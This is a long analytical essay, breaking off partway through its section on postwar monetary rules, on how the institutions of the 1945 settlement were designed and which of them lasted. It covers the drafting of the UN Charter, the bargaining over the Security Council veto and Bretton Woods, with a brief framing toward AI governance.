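# The postwar settlement of 1945: why some of its institutions lasted, and what that implies for AI governance

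## What was settled in 1945, and what it means for a settlement to last

The postwar settlement is the set of institutions and rules that the victors of the Second World War founded, or tried to found, between 1941 and 1949 to order the world after the war. It includes the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, rules for trade and civil aviation, and an attempt to put atomic energy under international control. Some of these institutions still do the work their founders gave them, others took up different work, and a few never opened. People who draft proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) often use the institutions that lasted as models, so it matters which ones lasted and in what sense.

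Most estimates of the war's dead fall between 60 and 80 million, the majority of them civilians. The Soviet Union alone lost about 27 million. The League of Nations, which the victors of the First World War had set up to prevent another, had lost all authority well before 1945.

When the war ended, a few governments held most of the power. The United States had fought without serious damage to its mainland, produced about half of the world's industrial output and held most of its monetary gold. It was the only country with atomic bombs until August 1949. The Soviet Union had the largest army in Europe and occupied much of the continent's east. Britain had won but depended on American credit, China was sliding back into civil war, and France had spent four years under occupation. These five became the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and each could veto any non-procedural decision.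 European empires still ruled most of Africa and much of Asia, and the people there had almost no say in the settlement. The UN began with 51 members and now has 193, many of them former colonies.

| Part of the settlement | Date | Purpose | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security Council | Charter signed June 1945 | Act against threats to peace | Impaired |
| International Monetary Fund | Agreed July 1944 | Keep exchange rates stable; lend to members short of foreign currency | Repurposed |
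| World Bank | Agreed July 1944 | Lend for reconstruction and development | Expanded |
| Trade rules | Tariff agreement 1947; charter for a trade organisation 1948 | Lower tariffs and limit discrimination | Absorbed |
| Civil aviation | Convention signed December 1944 | Common rules for international flight | Working |
| Atomic control | UN commission created January 1946 | Keep atomic energy to peaceful uses | Failed |

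### What a window is

Founding this many global bodies in under a decade is unusual. Political scientists call such a period a critical juncture, or more plainly, a window. *The Study of Critical Junctures* (Capoccia and Kelemen, 2007) defines it as a relatively short period in which particular people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome under study. Economic interests, habits of thought and existing organisations usually leave leaders little room to choose. During a window these limits loosen, so powerful people have more options and their choices have larger consequences.

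Whether a juncture counts as "short" depends on the length of the process it starts. In Capoccia and Kelemen's example, a decade can sensibly count as a juncture for an outcome a century later, but not for an outcome one year later. The eight years from 1941 to 1949 easily pass that test against the nearly eighty that have followed. Absolute length also matters, because the longer the situation stays fluid, the more likely it is that some constraint will return. In the 1940s, one such constraint was the rivalry between Washington and Moscow, which was already intensifying before the founders had finished.

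Path dependence comes after the window. It is the process by which an early choice makes later departures from it harder or less likely. The economist W. Brian Arthur illustrated it with an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may keep to either side of the road. Each driver who picks the left makes the left a better choice for the next driver, so everyone ends up on one side, and small accidents (a dog in the road, the placing of a traffic light) may decide which. Capoccia and Kelemen think this is the wrong picture of politics, and they cite the real history of driving. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests then spread the French standard across much of Europe. The settlement of 1945 resembles Napoleon's road rule more than Arthur's island, because a few governments with armies and money chose the rules and most others had to decide whether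 to join.

*Critical Junctures*, Capoccia's later survey of the field, reports Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo's account of what keeps a rule in place after it is adopted. When rules persist and someone enforces them, people expect them to last and invest in skills, technologies and organisations that fit them. As these investments accumulate, the rules become harder to replace. Airlines that train pilots and equip aircraft for one set of international procedures, for example, have reason to resist a second set. But if governments keep overturning or ignoring a rule, nobody invests in it, so it remains easy to overturn.

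Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, report the sociologist Stanley Lieberson's argument that even an institution with a high chance of reproducing itself at each step has a low chance of doing so over many steps. With a 98 per cent chance of surviving any given year, an institution has only about a one-in-five chance of surviving eighty. They also describe a rival explanation to path dependence, the constant cause. An institution may seem to have been locked in by its founding when an outside force is in fact sustaining it each year. If one rich member wants a body to exist and keeps paying for it, its stability is little evidence that its founders' decisions made it last.

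Capoccia and Kelemen also warn that a period of upheaval may open one institution to change but not another. Any claim about "the moment of 1945" therefore has to name the institution. Governments were already agreeing on texts for new monetary rules in July 1944, while the war was still on. The chance to set rules for atomic energy came only with the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. It is doubtful that colonial rule was open to change in London or Paris in 1945, even if people in Delhi and Hanoi thought it was.

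### Conditions that open a window and conditions that fill it

*What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer 2009) distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on what people can do, from productive conditions, which determine what new arrangement emerges while those constraints are loose. In 1945 the permissive conditions included the defeat of Germany and Japan, the discrediting of the League of Nations, and the memory of the tariffs and currency disorder of the 1930s. The productive conditions included draft texts that officials had been writing since early in the war, and an American government that wanted to carry them out and had the means.

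*The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* treats a permissive role as a matter of necessity and a productive role as a matter of sufficiency. This distinction helps explain why crises so often disappoint reformers. A crisis may be necessary for reform, but it is not sufficient without a draft, a sponsor and enough agreement among the powerful.

Scholars disagree about whether a crisis that leaves everything as it was can count as a window. Collier and Munck write, "no legacy, no critical juncture." They treat the crisis as a shock and reserve the term for the institutional innovation that may follow. Their example is the Great Depression, which did not directly contribute to the political changes that Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier traced in the labour movements of eight Latin American countries. Capoccia and Kelemen argue that such a period can be a juncture if change was possible and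 plausible, and the people in charge considered it but rejected it while the outcome was still uncertain. They call these cases near misses and treat the return to the old arrangement as one of the juncture's possible results.

The second definition is better for studying whether windows get used. If we count only the crises that produced lasting institutions, every window will appear to have been used, and we can't learn why some are used and others aren't. Capoccia's own research on democracies between the world wars compared crises in which democracy broke down with crises in which leaders' decisions helped to save it. Including both outcomes let him identify decisions that mattered in a way that studying breakdowns alone could not.

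The drawback of the looser definition is that anyone can declare a missed window after any disaster. Such a claim therefore needs evidence that the alternative was, in Capoccia's terms, historically available and not just imaginable. The collapse of the talks on international control of atomic energy meets this test, because the United States and the Soviet Union both put proposals before a UN commission in 1946 and diplomats argued over them for years. World government had eloquent campaigners in the same years, but no great power ever offered to give up its sovereignty to one, so its absence was not a missed window.

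### How much credit a founding deserves

Suppose an institution did follow from a window and did last. It might still have come about a few years later without the founders' efforts, and then they deserve less credit than its long life suggests. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, give a way to calculate how much less. Let *V* be the total value that a state of affairs contributes and *T* the time it lasts, given the founding. Let Δ*V* and Δ*T* be the differences that the founding makes to each, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then

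$$\text{Significance}=\frac{\Delta V}{\Delta T},\qquad \text{Persistence}=T,\qquad \text{Contingency}=\frac{\Delta T}{T}$$

and the product of the three is Δ*V*, the value that the founding added.

Suppose governments set up an institution in 1945 that lasts until 2025 and does one unit of good a year. If nothing like it would ever have existed otherwise, contingency is 1 and the founders' credit is 80 units. But if governments would otherwise have set up the same institution in 1955, and it would still have ended in 2025, then setting it up in 1945 added only ten of its eighty years. Contingency is then 1/8 and the credit is 1 × 80 × 1/8, or 10 units, even though the institution is just as useful and lasts just as long.

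That result depends on the ten extra years being worth the same as the others. If the first decade was worth three units a year, because a body that stabilizes a ruined world does most good early, then significance is 3 and the credit rises to 30. MacAskill and colleagues offer a second version of the framework, in which contingency is the share of total value that depends on the founding. The body's total value is now 100 units, so contingency is 30/100 instead of 1/8, but the final credit is still 30.

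Uncertainty about the alternative history makes a bigger difference. If the body had an even chance of appearing in 1955 and an even chance of never appearing, the expected gain is half of ten years plus half of eighty, or 45 years, which raises contingency from 1/8 to 9/16. Nobody can observe this probability, and it is hard to guess for the bodies of 1945, because by 1955 the Soviet Union had the bomb and Europe had split into armed blocs. A Security Council designed that year might have looked different, if anyone had managed to design it. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that their basic definitions are most intuitive where an event mainly adds time and leaves the value of the other years alone, which is not the case when a delay changes the institution's design.

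MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes while it is hot but can hardly alter once it has set. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, quotes MacAskill's phrase for this pattern, "early plasticity, later rigidity", and counts it among the contentious claims on which the book's argument rests. MacAskill also suggests that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, may make the present an unusually plastic time.

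There is little history to generalise from. Plant (2023), in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, finds no historical example in the book that convincingly meets all three of MacAskill's criteria. He doubts that the longest-lasting example, the abolition of slavery, depended on the early abolitionists for more than decades, and even a generous 300 years would be short in an argument about the next million. He also suspects special pleading in the argument that the present is unusually important, since people tend to think that their own time is special. Plant's objection concerns very long horizons and does not undermine the milder claim that a founding can shape the next eighty years.

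But the milder claim also rests on few cases. There have been only three attempts to reorder relations among the great powers after a general war in the past two centuries or so, in 1815, 1919 and 1945. The League of Nations, which came out of the 1919 attempt, was plastic at first but never became rigid, and within twenty years it existed in little more than name. Capoccia also surveys research on institutions that keep changing for as long as they exist, through piecemeal reform and reinterpretation, without ever becoming rigid. The idea that institutions are plastic early and rigid later is best treated as a hypothesis to check against each part of the settlement.

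### Three ways to survive

Checking it requires a clearer definition of survival. Capoccia, again following Levitsky and Murillo, separates the stability of a formal rule from its enforcement. A rule can formally exist for decades while nobody applies it. For international institutions, it helps to go further and distinguish survival in law, in function and as a norm.

An institution survives in law if its treaty is still in force and the body still exists. The UN's Military Staff Committee meets both conditions. The 1945 Charter assigned it to advise the Security Council on using the armed forces that member states would make available to the Council, and to direct those forces. No state ever concluded an agreement to supply them. Officers from the five permanent members still meet as the committee, but it has never directed a campaign.

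An institution survives in function if its job still gets done, whichever body does it. Trade is the clearest case of a function surviving without its intended legal form. Governments negotiated a charter for an International Trade Organization in 1948, but the American Congress never approved it and the organisation never came into being. A 1947 tariff agreement, meant as a stopgap, did the central part of the planned organisation's job for 47 years.

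A norm survives if states still obey the rule or at least invoke it. The plan for atomic control left no working institution behind, so it failed in law and in function. Yet no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, although for most of that time no treaty explicitly banned their use everywhere, and the one that now does has no nuclear-armed members. Whether this restraint comes from a norm or from fear of retaliation is disputed. Invoking a rule is weaker evidence of a norm's survival than obeying it, but it is still evidence. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its government claimed the right of self-defence under the UN Charter, which suggests that it still gave the Charter some weight.

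An institution can survive in law, in function or as a norm, and each kind of survival needs different evidence. To judge law, we check whether the treaty is still in force and whether the body still meets. To judge function, we compare the job set out in the founding text with the work the body does now. To judge a norm, we look at what states do and at the excuses they give when they break it. The International Monetary Fund clearly survives in law. Its function survives only in part, because it still lends to countries in trouble but no longer polices fixed exchange rates, which was half of its original purpose. The norm that a currency should keep a fixed value against the dollar has gone. Since the 1970s the Fund's members have been free to let their currencies float, and the largest economies mostly do.

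## Writing the United Nations Charter, 1939–1945

Many of the people who drafted the United Nations Charter had worked for the League of Nations, studied it or campaigned for it, and all of them had watched it fail. The League began work in 1920 without the United States. President Woodrow Wilson had led the planning, but the treaty creating the League failed to win the required two thirds of the Senate in November 1919 and again in March 1920. In the 1930s the League failed to stop Japan from seizing Manchuria or Italy from conquering Ethiopia. Germany left in 1933 and went on to take Austria and Czechoslovakia. The League expelled the Soviet Union for attacking Finland in December 1939, three months after the start of the world war that its founders had hoped to prevent.

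The League's rules made action difficult. Its Council normally needed the agreement of every member present, including the small states that held temporary seats. However, a party to a dispute could not block the Council's report on that dispute. Article 10 of the League's Covenant bound each member to protect the territory of all the others against aggression, but many governments, including Britain's, refused to act on that promise when aggression occurred.

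*Delivering on Ideas* (Ehrhardt 2022) uses Foreign Office files to reconstruct how British officials explained the League's failure. Gladwyn Jebb, who ran the office's postwar planning, called the League system "about as perfect as the human mind could derive" in a minute that Ehrhardt quotes. Its only trouble, he wrote, was that it did not work, because the great powers could not agree on essentials. Alexander Cadogan, the Foreign Office's senior civil servant, considered procedure less important than unity among the powers strong enough to impose their will. Charles Webster, a historian whom Jebb had brought into the work, blamed Article 10 in particular, because he thought a rigid definition of when to use force was as likely to hinder peace as to help it.

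Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI, has produced a shorter account of the Charter's making, van der Merwe and Hadshar's *Research note on the UN Charter*. They describe it as a rough note based on 20 hours of research and not reviewed by any specialist. It relies mainly on Stephen Schlesinger's book *Act of Creation* (2003) and on Ehrhardt's doctoral thesis. The note is useful on people and publicity but less reliable on rules. For example, it attributes the Senate's rejection of the League partly to the lack of an American veto, but the unanimity rule would have given the United States a veto in the League's Council on almost everything. The senators' main objection was to Article 10, which many of them read as a promise to send American soldiers to war without a decision by Congress.

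### Drafts in Washington and London

Leo Pasvolsky, an economist at the State Department, began work on a postwar organisation in 1939. The work stalled as the war spread and resumed in earnest in early 1942, when a subcommittee on international organisation was meeting for the first time. It met 45 times in nine months and produced a preliminary draft by March 1943. On 29 December 1943 the secretary of state, Cordell Hull, sent Roosevelt a revised outline. The State Department's *Memorandum by the Secretary of State to President Roosevelt* (1943) recommended a small Executive Council. By then, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar, the draft also had an assembly of all members, a court, a secretariat and a veto for the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and China.

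Public commitments had come more slowly. The Atlantic Charter, which Roosevelt and Churchill issued in August 1941, referred only vaguely to a future system of general security. The Declaration by United Nations of January 1942 was a wartime alliance and did not mention a permanent body. The four powers did not promise to create one until their Moscow declaration of October 1943. The Americans had a fairly complete outline two months after that first joint promise and eighteen months before anyone signed the Charter.

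In London, Jebb's department was also drafting plans. Its "Four Power Plan" of 1942, for an organisation centred on the great powers, had reached a third version by July 1943. In spring 1944 the department produced five memoranda that some officials called the World Order Papers. They proposed a World Council as the centre of action and a World Assembly as the centre of discussion. Jebb's paper on military matters ruled out an international police force because no great power would accept one. It proposed instead that each power earmark national forces for a Military Staff Committee to direct. The British chiefs of staff disliked even this, since they wanted to be free to move troops around a scattered empire, but they agreed to discuss it, partly because an organisation might keep the Americans committed to Europe.

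The planners had different reasons for wanting such a body. Van der Merwe and Hadshar divide the League's old supporters into idealists, who lost influence, and pragmatists such as Jebb and Webster, who kept it. Webster kept his influence but was not simply a pragmatist. Ehrhardt found that he had believed in an eventual world state since his student days and saw the new organisation as a step towards one. Jebb, who had little patience for such ideas, probably did not know this. He wanted a balance of power among the three strongest allies, and the Foreign Office also planned a Western European alliance in case the Soviet Union turned hostile. One official advised hiding this doctrine from the Americans, who thought balance-of-power politics wicked and peculiarly British. Vickery (2022), in *A Positive Peace*, finds that British policymakers also wanted better economic conditions and social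 justice, and did not treat the organisation only as an instrument of power politics.

Churchill was the chief obstacle in London. He had his own scheme for a Council of Europe, and in April 1944 he told a minister that there should perhaps be no world organisation, only a continental league and a four-power alliance. Webster spent an evening writing a six-page reply, which argued that Britain could not have the alliance without the organisation because the Americans would accept an alliance only in that form. The prime ministers of Canada, Australia and New Zealand broadly backed the Foreign Office's approach when they met in London that May, which helped the officials win the argument.

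Historians disagree about how much credit each government deserves. Hull wrote in his memoirs that the final proposals contained all the essential points of the American draft, and Schlesinger gives the United States most of the credit. Ehrhardt shows that British officials had reached a similar design, much of it taken from the League, before the British and American governments formally exchanged plans. He argues in his thesis, as van der Merwe and Hadshar report it, that British officials let the Americans take the credit so that American voters would support the result. If that is right, American claims of authorship are partly a product of British tactics and are weak evidence of who designed what.

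### Winning over the Senate and the public

Roosevelt and his officials did not want to repeat Wilson's defeat, so they brought legislators in early. Members of Congress sat on a State Department planning committee. In *Mr. Myron C. Taylor to President Roosevelt*, Taylor complained mildly that he had to postpone the committee's last meeting before the summer of 1943 because the congressional members were busy. In September 1943 the House of Representatives passed a resolution in favour of international machinery to keep the peace, by 360 votes to 29. The Senate passed a stronger resolution in November, by 85 to 5.

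The administration gave senior Republicans visible roles. Senator Arthur Vandenberg became a delegate to San Francisco, and John Foster Dulles, the party's leading voice on foreign policy, advised the delegation. According to a US State Department record, officials went through the whole draft with Dulles, and he generally agreed with it. Much of their long conversation was about voting in the Security Council and the future of colonial territories.

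In 1944 and 1945 the State Department also ran its first large publicity campaign, under the poet Archibald MacLeish, then an assistant secretary of state. It mailed an eight-page pamphlet with the draft proposals to more than 1.25 million people and sent a film, *Watchtower Over Tomorrow*, to groups around the country. Private organisations also distributed material. The Woodrow Wilson Foundation posted 318,000 free copies of the text and nearly went bankrupt, the League of Women Voters supplied 600 local chapters with a discussion guide, and another group printed a million copies of a cartoon history called *From the Garden of Eden to Dumbarton Oaks*.

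Public awareness and support grew in the same months. Van der Merwe and Hadshar, drawing on Schlesinger, report that 43 per cent of Americans had heard of the draft proposals in December 1944, 52 per cent in February 1945 and 60 per cent in March. Support for the coming conference was 60 per cent after Roosevelt's annual address to Congress in January and 80 per cent after he met Stalin and Churchill at Yalta in February. By April, 94 per cent knew the conference would take place.

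The note attributes these figures to the campaign, but they don't separate the effect of the pamphlets from that of the news. Victory was approaching and Yalta filled the front pages. The figure of 94 per cent is also not comparable with the earlier ones, because hearing about a conference is easier than knowing the name of a draft. Both houses of Congress had voted for an international organisation by huge margins a year before most of the pamphlets went out. The campaign may have kept that support from fading, which is harder to measure. The Senate consented to the Charter on 28 July 1945 by 89 votes to 2.

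### Dumbarton Oaks, Yalta and San Francisco

The four powers negotiated the draft at Dumbarton Oaks, a mansion in Washington, from 21 August to 7 October 1944. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan and would not meet with China, so the Americans and British met the Soviet delegation first and the Chinese afterwards. They agreed on the main organs of the new body and gave the Security Council primary responsibility for peace. They did not settle how the Council would vote, although van der Merwe and Hadshar list voting procedures among the things agreed there. Edward Stettinius, who led the American delegation, put this problem first in his report on the talks with the Soviet and British delegations, *Memorandum by the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius) to President Roosevelt* (1944). He named four other open points: the initial members, matters within a state's domestic jurisdiction,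 amendment, and the promotion of human rights.

The American, British and Soviet governments all accepted that great powers should have a veto, but they disagreed about whether a great power could use it in a dispute to which it was a party. The Soviet delegation wanted a veto on everything except procedure, and it did not count the decision to take up a dispute as procedure. The British held that no party to a dispute should vote, and the Americans held a similar view.

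Roosevelt tried to persuade the Soviet ambassador, Andrei Gromyko, in person. In *Extracts From the Personal Diary of the Under Secretary of State (Stettinius)*, Stettinius describes taking Gromyko to the president's bedroom one morning in September. Roosevelt told Gromyko that quarrelling husbands and wives in America may state their case but never vote on it, and warned that the Soviet proposal would have trouble in the Senate. Gromyko listened politely and indicated that he could yield on nearly everything else. Stalin replied within days that the Council had to work on the principle of unanimity among the four leading powers, in a message reprinted in *Québec Conference 1944 (OCTAGON)*, a collection of wartime documents. Cadogan had suggested a softer rule, under which the Council could ask a party not to vote and everyone would see whether it complied, but Stettinius records no progress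 with Gromyko on the main point.

Stettinius then had to decide whether to break off the talks. He worried that a public quarrel might damage military cooperation with Moscow and revive isolationism at home, so he recommended publishing what the delegations had agreed and leaving the voting question to the heads of government. The quarrel leaked anyway, and TIME's *Week of Oct. 4, 1944* (1944) reported that Russia wanted even an aggressor to have a veto and had the Baltic states in mind.

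Van der Merwe and Hadshar conclude that powers other than the United States and Britain contributed very little to the design. The conference records suggest more Soviet influence. At a private meeting Gromyko had requested, Stettinius and Cadogan agreed to restore a clause on expelling members, which became Article 6. The Soviet delegation had also proposed an international air force, and a weaker version of the idea survives in Article 45, which requires members to hold national air contingents ready for joint action. Soviet insistence also forced the compromise on voting that the Charter still contains.

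Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin settled the question of the veto at Yalta, in Crimea, between 4 and 11 February 1945. Stalin accepted an American formula under which a party to a dispute would have to abstain while the Council tried to resolve it peacefully, but every permanent member could veto enforcement, even against itself. *America at war! (1941–)*, another collection of documents, reprints the paper in which the State Department urged Roosevelt to press for this formula and warned that Latin American and other small states would be disillusioned if a great power could veto mere discussion.

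The three leaders also agreed to call a conference for April and to invite countries that had declared war on the Axis by 1 March. This helped address a concern recorded in the US State Department's *List of papers*. Stettinius feared losing six Latin American states as founding members because they had broken with the Axis without joining the wartime alliance. At Dumbarton Oaks, Gromyko had asked for sixteen seats, one for each Soviet republic. At Yalta, Stalin settled for two extra seats, for Ukraine and Byelorussia.

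Delegates from fifty countries met in San Francisco from 25 April to 26 June 1945, and about 2,300 newspaper people covered the conference. American intelligence was reading other delegations' cables, which gave Stettinius some warning of what they would accept. According to a US State Department minute, the sponsoring governments arrived with an understanding that they would hold to the Dumbarton Oaks draft and the Yalta formula. Smaller states still attacked the formula. Australia's foreign minister, Herbert Evatt, moved to remove the veto from decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes and lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Senator Tom Connally, one of the American delegates, tore up a copy of the draft in front of the committee and told the delegates they could go home and report that they had torn up the Charter.

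In early June the Soviet delegation reopened the question of whether a veto could stop the Council from discussing a dispute. President Harry Truman, who had taken office when Roosevelt died in April, had an envoy in Moscow raise it with Stalin, who gave way. The sponsors then issued a joint explanation of the voting rule. US State Department minutes show that they argued over its wording, and that China asked for a sentence to make clear that no single elected member would have a veto. Elected members of the League's Council had been able to block most decisions, because these required unanimity.

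The delegates signed the Charter on 26 June 1945. Poland had no government that all the sponsors recognised at the time of the conference, so it signed in October as the fifty-first founding member. The Charter entered into force on 24 October 1945, according to United Nations treaty records. The first General Assembly met on 10 January 1946 at the Methodist Central Hall in London (FCDO 2020).

### How the Charter works

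Article 2(4) of the Charter of the United Nations (1945) commits members to refrain from the threat or use of force against any state's "territorial integrity or political independence". The Dumbarton Oaks draft lacked these words, which smaller states got added at San Francisco. They come almost unchanged from Article 10 of the League Covenant, the clause that Webster had blamed. The Charter's duty is lighter, because League members had promised to defend one another's territory, whereas UN members promise not to attack it and leave collective defence to the Security Council.

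The Council first determines that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force, such as cutting trade, communications or diplomatic relations. If these fail, or if the Council thinks they would fail, it may use armed force. Members agree under Article 25 to carry out its decisions.

Article 43 has members promise the Council armed forces, assistance and rights of passage. Members owe only what they have promised in special agreements with the Council, which their legislatures may have to ratify, and without such an agreement the Council has nothing to call on. Van der Merwe and Hadshar therefore overstate the obligation when they describe it as a duty to provide forces on request. The drafters knew that these agreements would take time, so Article 106 had the five permanent members consult on joint action in the interim,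 which turned out to be long.

Self-defence is the main exception to the Charter's ban on force. Article 51 was added at San Francisco because Latin American governments, which had agreed on mutual defence in Mexico City in March 1945, feared that a veto could block it. Under the Dumbarton Oaks draft, a regional group needed the Council's permission to use force, so one veto from outside the Americas could have stopped them from helping a neighbour. Article 51 lets a state that suffers an armed attack defend itself, and lets others help it, until the Council has taken the measures necessary to restore peace. They must report their actions to the Council immediately. If a veto prevents the Council from taking any measures, it is unclear when this right ends.

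The General Assembly may discuss almost anything and recommend action, but its recommendations do not bind members. It controls the budget and divides the costs among members. The Charter gives the Security Council "primary" responsibility for security, rather than the monopoly Van der Merwe and Hadshar describe. The Assembly may make recommendations on a threat to peace so long as the Council is not dealing with it, a power that became useful once the Council was deadlocked.

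### Who could block what

The original Security Council had eleven members, five permanent and six elected for two years. Any seven could decide a procedural question. On everything else, Article 27 required seven votes that included all five permanent members. Seven fell between a simple majority of six and a two-thirds majority of eight. Roosevelt had told Gromyko that he could accept a simple majority.

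A resolution needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members, so it had to win over only two of the six elected members. Five elected members together could therefore defeat a proposal that all the great powers wanted, by leaving it with six votes. A single permanent member could block a resolution alone.

When a permanent member had to abstain as a party to a dispute, four permanent votes remained, so a resolution needed votes from three elected members, and four elected members could block it. The table sets out the main cases for the founding membership of 51.

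| Decision | What it needed | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Any 7 of the 11 Council members | Any 5 members |
| Peaceful settlement, no permanent member a party | 7 votes, including all 5 permanent members | Any 1 permanent member, or 5 elected members |
| Peaceful settlement, one permanent member a party | 7 votes, including the other 4 permanent members | Any 1 of those 4, or 4 elected members |
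| Sanctions or force | 7 votes, including all 5 permanent members, even a party | Any 1 permanent member, or 5 elected members |
| Calling a conference to review the Charter | Two thirds of the Assembly and any 7 Council members | 18 Assembly members, or any 5 Council members |
| Amending the Charter | Adoption and ratification by two thirds of members, with all 5 permanent members ratifying | Any 1 permanent member, or 18 members |

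A measure that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed in 1954 puts a number on this imbalance. Imagine the eleven members joining in support of a resolution one by one, in random order, and give the credit to the member whose vote makes it pass. An elected member earns the credit only by arriving seventh, after all five permanent members and exactly one other elected member. There are five choices for that other member, 6! orders for the six who came first and 4! for the four still to come, so each elected member's share is

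$$\frac{5\times 6!\times 4!}{11!}=\frac{1}{462}$$

The six non-permanent members together have 6/462, or about 1.3 per cent, of the voting power, and each permanent member has nearly 20 per cent. The measure treats every voting order as equally likely and so ignores alliances.

In 1946 the United States could usually defeat a Soviet proposal without a veto, because five withheld votes were enough and it could usually find four other members to vote with it or abstain. The Soviet Union could rely only on Poland, so it had to use its veto openly. The United States therefore cast no veto until 1970, although van der Merwe and Hadshar write that both superpowers were using their vetoes obstructively within a couple of years.

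The rules on amendment protect the rules on voting. Under Article 108, each permanent member can block any amendment, including one to its own veto, by refusing to ratify it. Article 109 allows for a conference to review the whole Charter. The note wrongly says that either a two-thirds vote of the Assembly or the votes of seven Council members can call one, when the Charter requires both. The Charter also did not schedule a conference for 1955, although the note implies it did. It only put the question on the agenda of the Assembly's tenth session and lowered the Assembly's threshold to a simple majority for that occasion, as a concession to opponents of the veto. No permanent member can veto the calling of a conference, but each can refuse to ratify whatever the conference proposes. The amendments that have passed, which a United Nations note dates to between 1965 and 1973, enlarged two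 of the organisation's councils and adjusted the voting numbers to match.

### What could have gone differently

Some form of great-power veto was close to inevitable by 1944. It was in the American draft of December 1943, the Soviet Union would not join without one, and few people in Washington thought that the Senate would let a foreign majority send American troops to war. In all the quarrels at Dumbarton Oaks, no great power proposed doing without a veto. Van der Merwe and Hadshar also conclude that a veto was close to inevitable, and their mistake about the League does not undermine that conclusion.

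The scope of the veto was more open. Britain and the United States wanted to bar parties to a dispute from voting on it at all, and in September 1944 some American delegates drafted a further alternative, recorded in *Memorandum for Mr. Stettinius* (1944). It meets Capoccia's test of a historically available alternative, at least until Yalta. But Britain and the United States were unlikely to hold out for it while they still needed the Red Army against Germany. Bargaining did change the rules for peaceful settlement, where Stalin gave up a party's right to vote and later the right to block discussion. He gave up nothing on enforcement, and it is hard to see what would have persuaded him to.

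Van der Merwe and Hadshar put the decisive moment later, when members developed habits about which questions counted as substantive. The Charter leaves less room for this than they suggest. Article 27 gives permanent members a veto over all matters that are not procedural, and the Assembly can admit new members or appoint a secretary-general only on the Council's recommendation. Under the sponsors' joint statement at San Francisco, permanent members could also veto the decision on whether a matter is procedural. The drafters chose to exclude the veto in some cases, such as the election of judges to the International Court of Justice. Later practice did narrow the veto in one respect, because the Council came to let decisions pass when a permanent member abstained, though a literal reading of "concurring votes" suggests that an abstention should block them.

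France's seat depended more on circumstance. In 1942 France was partly occupied and its government at Vichy was collaborating with Germany. Roosevelt distrusted Charles de Gaulle, the leader of the Free French, and did not recognise his government until October 1944. Van der Merwe and Hadshar credit the seat largely to Churchill, who wanted another European power to balance American influence. Ehrhardt's evidence indicates that the idea began earlier, with officials below Churchill. Jebb's outlines of 1942 already listed France as a possible member of the inner group, and in the memoranda of 1944 it was expected to join once it had recovered its greatness. The Dumbarton Oaks draft reserved a permanent seat for France "in due course".

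By the eve of Yalta, the Americans had come to support a permanent seat for France. Pasvolsky, in *Recommended Action on Points Which Must Be Decided at The Three-Power Meeting*, advised making France the fifth sponsor of the San Francisco conference. France declined the invitation because it had had no part in the earlier talks, which may explain the note's remark that it needed persuading to take its seat. The seat was therefore highly contingent in 1942 but fairly secure by early 1945. Its effect on the Council has been modest. Without France, a Council of four permanent and seven elected members would have needed three elected votes to pass a resolution instead of two, and France has not cast a veto since 1989.

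The Charter's language on human rights was also uncertain, and private groups had some influence on it. The State Department invited 42 American organisations to San Francisco as consultants but left out isolationists and campaigners for world government. Van der Merwe and Hadshar credit the consultants with three modest gains: a mention of education, the human-rights language and an accompanying commission, and Article 71 on consulting non-governmental organisations. Nobody listened to their views on the veto or colonial territories.

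The consultants probably deserve some credit for the Charter's additional references to human rights, but part of the American government and much of Latin America already favoured moving in that direction. Stettinius's list from September 1944 shows that the American delegation was pressing for human rights at Dumbarton Oaks, and the published draft mentioned them once. Several Latin American delegations wanted much more, and Panama brought a full declaration of rights to San Francisco. The consultants lobbied Stettinius in early May, and the final Charter refers to human rights in the preamble and six articles.

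Article 68 says that the Economic and Social Council "shall" set up a commission for the promotion of human rights, whereas Article 71 says only that it "may" consult private organisations. This difference in wording turned out to matter. The commission, chaired by Eleanor Roosevelt, the president's widow, drafted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The General Assembly adopted its thirty articles on 10 December 1948, with 48 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions, from the Soviet bloc, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Berlin was under Soviet blockade at the time, and even a short delay might have lost the declaration some of those votes. The declaration was not binding, and the Charter kept the UN out of matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of its members. Governments did not agree on two binding treaties based on the declaration until 1966, and the treaties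 took another ten years to come into force.

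## Rules for money, trade and civil aviation, 1942–1950

While diplomats argued about the veto, other officials wrote rules for money, trade and civil aviation. Forty-four governments agreed on the text of the monetary rules at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944, a month before the Dumbarton Oaks talks opened. Fifty-two governments met in Chicago that November to discuss aviation. Trade took longest, and the governments that met in Havana did not finish writing a charter until March 1948.

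The United States and Britain did most of the bargaining in all three negotiations, and disagreed about something important in each. On money, Britain gave way on the main point. On aviation, the two governments moved their dispute out of the main treaty. On trade, they and many other countries settled their differences by adding exceptions to the charter, which the American Congress never approved.

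### Who has to adjust

Under the interwar gold standard, a country that spent more abroad than it earned paid the difference in gold. To stop the loss, its central bank raised interest rates, which cut spending until wages and prices fell and the country's goods became cheap enough to sell abroad. Wages fall slowly, so much of the adjustment came as unemployment. A country with a surplus was under no such pressure and could let gold pile up without letting its prices rise, as the United States and France largely did in the late 1920s. When the debtors all cut spending and the creditors don't raise theirs, total demand falls.

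Voters would not put up with this for long. Britain left gold in September 1931, other countries followed, and governments turned to devaluation, import quotas and currency blocs. In *Reform or Realignment*, Hamilton (2025) argues that the spread of democracy had made the old method of adjustment untenable. He cites the economist Ragnar Nurkse, who studied the interwar currencies and concluded that governments could no longer keep exchange rates stable through depression and unemployment.

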